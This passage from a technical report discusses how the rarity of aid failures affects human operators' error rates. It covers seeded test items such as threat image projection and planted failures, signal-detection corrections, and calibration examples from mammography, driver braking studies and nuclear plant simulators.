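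When blasts were rare in the feedback as well, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and mistook about 10% to 15% of the other cells for blasts. These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, so the two rates became much more similar. If sensitivity stayed the same and the two rates became equal, each would be about 23%. Participants would then miss far fewer blasts, but their total error rate would rise from 17% or 18% to about 23% because most cells are not blasts.

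Balanced feedback raised the share of blasts among all the images participants saw from 20% to only 30%. Participants could not be sure how many blasts the unlabelled images contained, so they may have judged the prevalence mostly from the feedback. Because the prizes depended entirely on the test images, participants also had an incentive to use the criterion that was best for those images, even if it was too lenient for the rest. Airport screeners whose jobs depend on their TIP hit rate have a similar incentive.

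### Probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers

Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the other half used a slider to state the probability that the cell was a blast. When blasts were rare in the feedback, individuals missed about as many with the slider as with yes-or-no answers, counting any probability below 50% as "no". But when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers for each image, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, and the averaged probabilities missed far fewer.

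Epping and colleagues then used the test images to correct the stated probabilities. Their correction changes a stated probability p into f(p):

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The logarithms convert probabilities into a scale on which β shifts every answer up or down by the same amount and α makes answers more or less extreme. The values of α and β are those that best fit the known answers to the test images.

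Correcting each participant separately raised individual misses to about 58% and reduced false alarms to about 3%. These rates are close to what the ideal-criterion formula predicts, although Epping and colleagues describe the result as an overcorrection. With a d′ of 1.5 and a prevalence of 20%, an observer who regards misses and false alarms as equally bad should miss about 58% of the blasts and mistake about 5% of the other cells for blasts. The correction also reduced the total error rate from about 17% or 18% to 14%.

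A second correction, applied to the average of nine people's corrected answers, reduced misses to about 9% while false alarms stayed near 3%. Averages need this correction because they do not add up different people's evidence. Suppose two people each start from the 20% prevalence, look at the same cell, and conclude that the chance of a blast is 40%. Their average is 40%, but if their evidence is independent, the combined chance is 64%. About three quarters of the images with uncorrected averages between 29% and 43% were blasts.

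This procedure improves the labels without changing how people produce them. Crowd-level correction is not possible for an operator who works alone. Even after an individual correction, that operator would still miss most of the rare cases unless the organisation also set a cut-off below 50%.

### The effect of seeding on the people measured

Seeding raises the prevalence that people experience. If p is the natural prevalence and seeded targets make up a share s of all cases, the new prevalence is

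prevalence with seeding = s + (1 − s) × p

| Setting | Natural prevalence | With seeding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in the study by Evans and colleagues | 0.3% | about 1% | about 3 times |
| Baggage screening, if 1 bag in 100,000 contained a real threat | 0.001% | 2.9% | 2,900 times |
| An aid that fails in 0.1% of cases, with planted failures in another 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |

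Seeding test items at a given rate changes the measurement conditions more when real events are rarer. Almost every threat an airport screener finds is a fake one inserted by threat image projection (TIP), so the TIP hit rate would hardly differ whether one bag in 1,000 or one in a million held a real threat.

In other experiments, people detected a larger share of targets when targets were more frequent. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were 25. The improvement can also last after targets become rare again. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues had airport screeners search five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many prohibited items. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better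 on that set, and part of the benefit carried over to the fifth. If an organisation seeds items for a month and then stops, its staff may therefore still be more alert than they were before.

If an organisation seeds test items permanently and staff cannot tell them from real ones, seeding should improve detection of real events just as much as detection of test items. The measured error rate is then accurate for that workplace, but too low for a similar workplace without seeding.

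Epping and colleagues recommend separate test items for measurement and feedback, with targets as common in the measurement set as in the real work. This solves the problem for blasts at 20% prevalence, but for rare aid failures it would require as many cases as an unseeded laboratory study.

A less burdensome compromise is to add only failures, and very few of them. Suppose a hospital plants a failure in 0.1% of cases, which doubles the natural prevalence. A radiologist who reads 50 images a day would see about 12 planted failures a year and need more than eight years to see 100. Thirty radiologists would see about 360 a year in total, enough to estimate the department's conditional error rate with a standard error of less than 3 percentage points. The hospital could learn how its radiologists perform as a group, but it could not fairly assess any one of them without planting failures much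 more often.

### Planted aid failures

Baggage screening offers an unusually safe way to plant an aid failure. Some airports could combine TIP with detectors that automatically highlight guns and knives. CASRA (2025), a Swiss centre for security research, ran an eye-tracking experiment to test whether screeners do worse when such a detector misses a threat. TIP could measure this at a working checkpoint if it projected an image of a gun and the detector left it unmarked. A screener who missed the image would put nobody at risk.

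A hospital could similarly use fictitious patients, as Evans and colleagues did, and attach wrong advice to their images. If a radiologist followed the advice, the hospital would only have to stop the report before anyone tried to contact the patient. This is much harder in air traffic control or at a chemical plant, where an operator who spends time on a fictitious emergency neglects real aircraft or equipment.

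The most realistic test would alter the advice on real cases. For example, prescribing software could hide a correct alert about a dangerous dose, record whether the doctor noticed the problem, and then show the alert before the prescription reached the pharmacy. If the delayed alert failed to appear, the test could cause a patient to receive a dangerous dose.

Suppose such software handles 1,000 prescriptions a day and naturally fails on one of them. Without seeding, doctors miss 60% of failures, which leads to 0.6 harmful prescriptions a day. The hospital then plants ten failures a day, and doctors become more careful and miss only 40%. Natural failures now cause 0.4 harmful prescriptions a day. Doctors also miss four planted failures a day, and the software has to stop all of these. If it fails to stop more than 5% of them, the test does more harm than it prevents. In general, where q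 is the conditional error rate before seeding, q′ the rate with seeding, and r the share of missed planted failures that the software fails to stop, seeding reduces harm only if

s × q′ × r < p × (q − q′)

The left side grows with every failure the hospital plants, and the right side is limited by how often the aid fails naturally. Planting failures in real cases is therefore hardest to justify for very reliable aids, even though ordinary records of those aids contain the fewest failures to study.

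The formula leaves out the effect on trust. The doctors in this example would see the software fail up to 11 times as often as it does in normal use, and might start to override correct alerts. In the Berlin experiments on wrong diagnoses, trust took most of a session to recover from a single early failure. Telling doctors afterwards which failures were planted would correct their impression of the software, but it could also teach them that most failures are only tests. A doctor who questioned some advice and got no message saying it was a test might then accept it, just as TIP feedback can falsely reassure a screener.

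## Correcting a measured error rate for rare failures

Suppose participants in an experiment receive wrong advice in 50% of cases and follow 16% of that wrong advice. An analyst wants to apply this result to an aid that gives wrong advice in 1% of cases at work. Using 16% unchanged would assume that operators catch the same share of failures when failures are 50 times rarer, but most experiments that varied prevalence suggest they catch a smaller share. The analyst can estimate a new rate from signal detection theory, from a change that other researchers measured in a different task, or from a curve fitted to results at several failure rates. The estimates here range from below 20% to 90%.

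### Adjusting the criterion part of the way

The ideal-criterion formula contains a term for prevalence, ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, which assumes that people adjust fully to how rare the signal is. Most people adjust less, so an analyst can multiply this term by a factor k:

x = d′/2 + k × ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Here k is the share of the ideal adjustment that people make. (In the mammogram section, the same letter stood for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.)

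Suppose the participants also rejected 16% of the correct advice. Their d′ was then 2 and their criterion was 1.0, which is ideal at a prevalence of 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, a full adjustment adds ln(99)/d′ = 4.6/2 = 2.3 to the criterion.

| k | Criterion x | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 34% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 56% | 1.6% |
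| 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The result depends heavily on k, so the analyst needs a reason for choosing a value. Any study that reports misses and false alarms at two prevalences can be used to estimate k. For each prevalence, the analyst multiplies d′ by the distance between the criterion and the midpoint of the two distributions, then divides the change in this product by the change in ln((1 − p)/p). The estimate is about 0.6 for the drivers who judged road hazards with feedback and about 0.16 for the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues. These values would correct the 16% to 65% and 26%, respectively.

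People may also have a low k because they follow a fixed rule. In their judgment task, Kneeland and colleagues displayed a line marking the criterion that is best when both answers are equally common. Someone who always followed that line would have a k of 0 at any prevalence, and a strict checking procedure could have the same effect on operators.

A wrong belief about the aid also changes k. An operator who thinks the aid fails in 5% of cases, and adjusts fully to that belief, has a k of about 0.64 if the true rate is 1%. The participants in the experiment may also have misjudged the failure rate. If they expected failures in 20% of cases instead of 50%, their criterion already included part of the adjustment, and a k of 0.5 would raise the error rate to 42% instead of 56%.

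For an experiment in which the criterion was not ideal to begin with, the analyst can apply the same adjustment directly to the measured rate:

corrected rate = Φ(z(measured rate) + k × change in log odds / d′)

The log odds are ln((1 − p)/p). This version requires d′, which can't be calculated without the rate at which participants rejected correct advice. With a k of 0.5, the corrected rate would be 40% if they rejected 2% of correct advice (a d′ of about 3) and 90% if they rejected half of it (a d′ of 1). This method therefore can't be used on a paper that reports only the 16%.

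The method also assumes that operators at work are as sensitive as the participants were. If d′ falls from 2 to 1.5 because operators check less carefully, a k of 0.25 gives 51% instead of 34%, and a k of 0.5 gives 78% instead of 56%.

Operators may also stop checking some cases altogether. If they accept the advice without looking in a share a of cases, then

conditional error rate = a + (1 − a) × miss rate when checking

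With a k of 0.25 and no checking in 40% of cases, operators would follow 60% of the wrong advice. The ideal-criterion formula cannot predict a, because it describes how people weigh evidence they have already collected. An analyst would have to estimate a from other data, such as logs of which readings operators opened.

### Borrowing the change from another task

An analyst who has no estimate of k can use the change in miss rate that researchers measured elsewhere. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed 12% of cancers at a prevalence of 50% and 30% at about 1%. The calculation has three steps:

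1. Convert both miss rates to z-scores. They are −1.17 for 12% and −0.52 for 30%, a difference of 0.65.
2. Divide by the change in log odds, which rise from 0 to 4.6. The slope is 0.14.
3. Multiply the slope by the change in log odds for the aid, add the result to the z-score of the measured rate, and convert back. For the example, −1.00 + 0.65 is −0.35, which corresponds to a miss rate of 36%.

The slope cancels here because the aid and the mammograms have the same two prevalences, but it matters for other failure rates. If the aid failed in 0.1% of cases, the log odds would change by 6.9 and the corrected rate would be 49%.

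The radiologists had formed their expectations over years at the clinic's usual prevalence of about 0.3%. Using 0.3% instead of 1% lowers the slope to 0.11 and the corrected rate to 31%. Evans and colleagues thought the increase to 1% was too small to change how people search.

Sampling error affects the corrected rate more than this choice does. The 95% confidence interval for the clinical miss rate runs from 19% to 44%, and that range alone gives corrected rates between 24% and 51%. The slope also includes the effects of every other difference between a clinic and a laboratory. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting cases, in a future study, into both screening and the follow-up examinations of women with suspicious findings, where cancers are much more common. This would give a slope from two clinical settings, although follow-up examinations differ from screening in other ways.

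Nothing guarantees that people respond to rare aid failures as radiologists respond to rare cancers. Slopes from the other experiments give very different answers:

| Source of the slope | Change in target prevalence | Change in miss rate | Slope | 16% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road hazards, no feedback on individual answers | 50% to 4% | 23.6% to 26.6% | 0.03 | 19% |
| Several kinds of mass, cancers without a box | 50% to 4% | 13.5% to 16.3% | 0.04 | 20% |
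| Mammograms read by radiologists | 50% to 1% | 12% to 30% | 0.14 | 36% |
| Road hazards, full feedback | 50% to 4% | 18.2% to 39.7% | 0.20 | 47% |
| Tools among other objects | 50% to 1% | 7% to 30% | 0.21 | 48% |
| One familiar cancer, no box | 50% to 2% | 1.7% to 25.8% | 0.38 | 77% |

The two rows on cancers without a box come from the Warwick prompt experiments. They are the closest to aid failures, because the aid failed to mark the cancer, but their results differ widely, at 20% and 77%. The 20% deserves less weight because it comes from the experiment in which participants reported masses in a large share of healthy images. Even without it, an analyst could reach almost any conclusion by choosing a convenient study. Before looking at the slopes, it is better to decide which workplace features matter, such as whether operators learn of their errors and can skip the check.

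### Scaling by the first-event ratio

A simpler correction uses the flight simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, in which pilots missed 48% of first abnormal events and 29% of later ones. The risk ratio is 48% divided by 29%, or 1.7. The odds ratio, which compares misses per detected event, is 0.48/0.52 divided by 0.29/0.71, or 2.3.

Multiplying the 16% miss rate by the risk ratio gives 26%. Applying the odds ratio instead raises the odds of a miss from 0.19 (0.16/0.84) to 0.43, which is a miss rate of 30%. The two answers are close because 16% is fairly low. At a measured rate of 65%, such as the commission error rate of Skitka's students, the risk ratio would give 108%, which is impossible, and the odds ratio would give 81%.

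The risk ratio also gives a different answer if the analyst counts catches instead of misses. Pilots caught 52% of first events and 71% of later ones, a ratio of 0.73. Multiplying the 84% of failures that participants caught by 0.73 gives 62%, so they would miss 38%, compared with 26% when the analyst counts misses. The odds ratio gives a miss rate of 30% either way, so odds are the safer scale.

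Neither ratio describes the effect of prevalence, because the correction is the same whether the aid fails in 1% of cases or in 0.001%. The correction applies only to the first aid failure an operator meets, so it is irrelevant for someone who handles 50 cases a day with the aid in the example. Someone who handles ten cases a year for 30 years meets about three failures. About a third of the failures such operators meet are therefore first ones, and their average error rate over all the failures would be about 20%.

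The pooled odds ratio also combines different kinds of events. The ratio for events inside the cockpit would leave the rate at 16%, while the ratio for events outside the window would raise it to 39%, or to 24% if flights with highway-in-the-sky displays were left out. The phase of flight may matter as well, since pilots missed 20% of events while taxiing, 39% on approach and 47% in cruise.

### Fitting a curve to several failure rates

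If an experiment tests several failure rates, an analyst can fit a curve to the results and read off the error rate at a 1% failure rate. The Berlin alarm experiment tested four failure rates. The table compares its results with two straight-line fits, one to the z-scores and log odds, as in the borrowed slope, and one to the percentages themselves.

| Aid-failure prevalence | Measured error rate | Line through z-scores | Line through percentages |
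|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| 25% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| 12.5% | 42% | 40% | 42% |
| 6% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1% | – | 75% | 54% |
| 0.1% | – | 93% | 54% |

Both curves fit the measured rates to within about two percentage points, far less than the sampling error, but they differ by 21 points at 1% prevalence and by 39 points at 0.1%. If the analyst shifts each curve to pass through 16% at 50% prevalence, they give 72% and 64% for the aid in the example.

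The data cannot show which curve is right because the curves differ only at failure rates that nobody measured. Testing more participants at the same four rates would not help. The line through percentages levels off, as it would if some operators check every case whatever the failure rate, while the line through z-scores keeps rising towards 100%. The true curve could even jump at very low failure rates if people ignore failures that they regard as practically impossible.

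Testing a wide range of prevalences can still leave a long extrapolation to rare failures. Epping and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students classified blood cells, with cancerous cells making up 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of a block. Students knew the percentage before each block, and they missed fewer cancerous cells when these were more common. At 10% prevalence, they missed 51.1%. On the log-odds scale, the step from 10% to 1% is longer than the step from 50% to 10%, so extending a curve fitted to such data to 1% would more than double the range of low prevalences it covers.

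### Failures that differ from the planted ones

These corrections all assume that the aid's failures in real use are as easy to spot as those in the experiment. An experimenter who plants errors may choose obvious ones, so that experts agree on the right answer, or subtle ones, so that the task isn't trivial. Real failures may cluster in difficult cases where the operator struggles too. Others may be easier to spot, such as a dose wrong by a factor of 1,000.

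A moderate difference in difficulty can matter as much as prevalence. If real failures had a d′ of 1.5 instead of 2, and operators kept their criterion at 1.0, they would miss 31% instead of 16%. With a d′ of 2.5, they would miss 7%. An experimenter can reduce this problem by showing participants real failures of the aid.

The analyst also has to choose the right prevalence, which for an aid that raises alerts is the share of alerts that are wrong. This share can be higher at work than in the experiment, as in the aneurysm study. If it is 50% in the experiment and 90% at work, the correction lowers the error rate. With a d′ of 2 and a k of 0.5, the error rate would fall from 16% to 6%.

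### Corrections for surprised drivers

Road researchers faced a similar problem in the 1960s. They could easily measure how fast drivers brake when they expect a signal, but engineers needed to know how fast drivers brake when surprised. Johansson and Rumar (1971), in *Drivers' brake reaction times*, measured a large group of drivers who expected to brake and a small group both when expecting to brake and when surprised. They multiplied the large group's times by the small group's ratio of surprised to expected times. Their earlier report, *Driver's brake-reaction times* (1965), gives the group sizes as 321 and 5.

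Herrstedt (2007) describes the procedure in *Reaktionstid*, a Danish literature review. Police stopped the drivers in the large group, who were told that they would hear a horn within the next 10 kilometres and should brake as soon as they heard it. Drivers in the small group had a device in their own cars that made a loud noise until they braked. It could go off after a few hours of driving or after several days.

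Surprise made the braking times about 1.35 times as long. After the correction, the median was 0.9 seconds, and an estimated quarter of drivers needed more than 1.2 seconds. According to Herrstedt, a similar 1984 study by Olson and colleagues found a factor of 1.75. With that factor, the corrected median would have been about 1.2 seconds.

Researchers later measured surprised drivers directly. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object, with 95% of responses within 2.0 seconds. In another study that Herrstedt summarises, the mean was 1.5 seconds. Both means are longer than the corrected median of 0.9 seconds, so the original correction factor may have been too small. The comparison is rough, because a few slow drivers can pull a mean above the median, and it takes longer to recognise an object than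 to hear a noise.

Road designers dealt with the uncertainty by adding a margin. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), a handbook from the association of US state highway officials, uses a reaction time of 2.5 seconds because that was enough for about 90% of drivers in one of the studies it reviewed. According to the handbook, 2.5 seconds is not enough for the most complex situations. Herrstedt notes that the value dates from 1954, before the Swedish experiment, and that nobody knows the original reason for it.

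The correction factor determines whether the corrected time stays below the design value. About 10% of the drivers who expected the horn needed 1.5 seconds or more. Multiplying 1.5 seconds by 1.35 gives 2.0 seconds, well below the design value, but multiplying it by 1.75 gives 2.6 seconds, slightly above it.

Researchers could use the same design for aid failures. They would test a large group with frequent failures and a smaller group with both frequent and rare ones, then use the smaller group's odds ratio to correct the larger group's error rate. Five people would be too few, because each aid failure shows only whether the person caught it, whereas each braking trial gives a time. If 50 people each met one rare failure and missed 36% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 50%. The smaller group should also meet the rare failure first, because people who have just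 seen many failures may remain alert.

Johansson and Rumar avoided a related problem by discarding each driver's first three measurements with the device, since drivers needed time to get used to it. Their factor therefore describes a driver who has heard the noise before and knows it will come again some day. In a study of aid failures, the equivalent trials would be the most informative. Herrstedt reports that Johansson and Rumar warned against applying laboratory braking times directly to traffic.

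### Simulator and field data from nuclear plants

In the early 1980s, researchers working for the NRC tried to calibrate simulator results against real events. A draft standard on nuclear plant design specified how much time operators needed to carry out a safety action before the plant should do it automatically. It allowed more time for rare and severe events. Few records of response times in real emergencies existed, so the researchers timed crews in training simulators. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* aimed to compare these times with plant records so that engineers could apply simulator results to real plants with more confidence. Response time ran from the start of an event to the first correct manual action.

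Krois and Haas (1985) summarise the results in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*. Experienced operators of boiling water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than at their plants. Less experienced operators of pressurised water reactors took at least as long in the simulator as operators usually did in the field. Simulator and field times were closer when the researchers used field data from the plant the simulator was modelled on. A single correction factor for all operators would therefore have been badly wrong for one type of reactor.

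Krois and Haas thought that operators in a training session would expect emergencies and so notice the symptoms sooner. Frequent aid failures create the same problem. The data are not enough to determine how much of the sixfold difference this expectation explains. The plan had assumed that plants would have enough field data for a calibration, but many event reports lacked the times that the researchers needed. Staff who kept plant logs by hand also usually rounded times to the nearest minute and often wrote the entries some time after the event, so an operator who acted within 20 seconds could appear in the log as having taken a minute.

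Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues (1984), in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, concluded from the comparison that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for deciding which tasks to give to operators. Enough time is necessary but not sufficient for an operator to be reliable. They instead built a computer model of operator performance and tested its predictions against field data on one kind of event, the failure of a relief valve. They found that the predictions generally agreed with the data, but called for more extensive tests.

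A later report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that researchers often cannot apply the findings of one simulator study to another, because plants and study designs differ. The same objection applies to slopes taken from studies of mammograms or road hazards.

Response times are still useful for a correction when operators have to act within a limited time. Krois and Haas report that operators' response times followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a normal curve. If every response takes r times as long, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, the share of late responses becomes

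corrected rate = Φ(z(measured rate) + ln(r)/σ)

The median and upper quartile that Johansson and Rumar calculated for surprised drivers imply a σ of about 0.43. Suppose 16% of operators respond too late in an experiment and their response times vary as much as the drivers' did. Multiplying those times by 1.35 would raise the share who respond too late to 38%, and multiplying them by 1.75 would raise it to 62%. A modest delay can therefore cause many more misses when the time limit is tight, as in the cockpit simulations where a malfunction lasted ten seconds.

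This calculation covers only people who eventually respond. Wickens and colleagues distinguish between somewhat surprising events, which people often respond to more slowly, and truly surprising ones, which they may miss altogether. Someone who never looks at the gauge has no response time, so a correction based on delays would leave out these errors.

### Reader studies with extra disease cases

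Developers of software for radiologists often test it on cases in which disease is much more common than in practice. These enriched studies may show fairly well whether readers can separate diseased from healthy cases, since prevalence did not change this ability in the laboratory work by Gur and colleagues. They are less useful for predicting how many cases readers will miss.

Many of these studies compare readers with and without the aid on the same cases. Any effect of prevalence may not cancel out when the difference between the two miss rates is measured in percentage points. Suppose readers miss 16% of cancers when the aid gives wrong advice and 5% when they have no aid. If rarity adds 0.65 to the z-scores of both miss rates, the rates become 36% and 16%, and the gap grows from 11 points to 20.

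The effect of rarity may also be larger with an aid. In the Warwick experiments with one familiar cancer, the z-score of the miss rate rose by about 1.2 when readers had no aid and by about 1.5 for cancers the aid left unmarked. An enriched study could then underestimate the harm of a missing prompt, even after being corrected with data from unaided readers. To claim that readers catch most of the software's errors, a developer would need some data collected at a realistic prevalence.

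### Entering the corrected rate in a risk analysis

In the experiment, the advice was wrong in 50% of cases and participants made errors in 16% of those, so the error rate across all cases was 8%. At work, the advice is wrong in 1% of cases and the corrected error rate for those is 36%, so the rate across all cases is about 0.36%. The error rate when the advice is wrong is therefore more than twice as high at work as in the experiment, but the rate across all cases is lower by a factor of about 22.

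The per-case rate cannot exceed 1%, because the aid fails in only 1% of cases. It is 0.16% if operators catch the same share of failures as the participants did. If rarity does not improve detection, the correction can therefore raise it by a factor of at most about 6. Uncertainty about the aid's failure rate could easily matter more. An analyst who has seen the aid handle 300 cases without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, even if the true rate is 0.01%.

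The correction has a larger effect if the analysis relies on several people checking the same advice. If two operators work independently, the chance that both miss a failure is 2.6% at a conditional error rate of 16%, and 13% at a rate of 36%. A majority vote can even increase the miss rate. If three independent operators each miss 56% of failures, the majority will miss 59%. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells made up 10% of the blood cell images, a majority vote among seven students missed more of them than the average student did.

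Analysts should not apply several of these corrections in sequence, because they overlap. The slope from the mammogram study already includes any change in criterion and any loss of sensitivity, so adding a shift based on k would count the same effect twice. The first-event ratio overlaps with both, because people who have never seen a failure also expect failures to be rare. If the methods give different results, the reported range should cover them.

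A single number would hide the choices behind it. For the example, an entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured conditional error rate | 16% |
| Aid-failure prevalence in the experiment | 50% |
| Aid-failure prevalence at work | 1% |
| Method | Slope from the mammogram study, on the z-score scale |
| Corrected conditional error rate | 36% |
| Range | 19% to 77%, from slopes in other tasks |
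| Per-case error rate | 0.36% (0.19% to 0.77%) |
| Not included | First failures, differences in difficulty, cases that operators don't check |

The range reflects a choice of studies, not random sampling, so it is not a confidence interval. It excludes the 90% figure given by k = 1 because neither the drivers nor the radiologists adjusted that far. An analyst with reason to think operators have stopped checking should extend the range upwards.

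The entry needs to include the prevalence of aid failures in the experiment because other analysts may reuse the corrected rate. Someone who finds 36% in a database without an explanation may mistake it for a measured rate and correct it again, which would give 62%. Someone else may apply it to an aid that fails in 20% of cases, where it would probably be too high.

The analyst can then run the risk analysis with both ends of the range. If the plant or hospital would make the same decision at 19% and at 77%, a more precise estimate is unnecessary. If the decision changes, even a little data from real work can help. Suppose the organisation finds ten aid failures and can establish whether the operator caught each one. If operators miss 90% of failures, they have a 93% chance of missing at least eight of the ten, but if they miss 36%, the chance is below 1%. Distinguishing a 36% miss rate from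 a 50% one would take well over a hundred failures.
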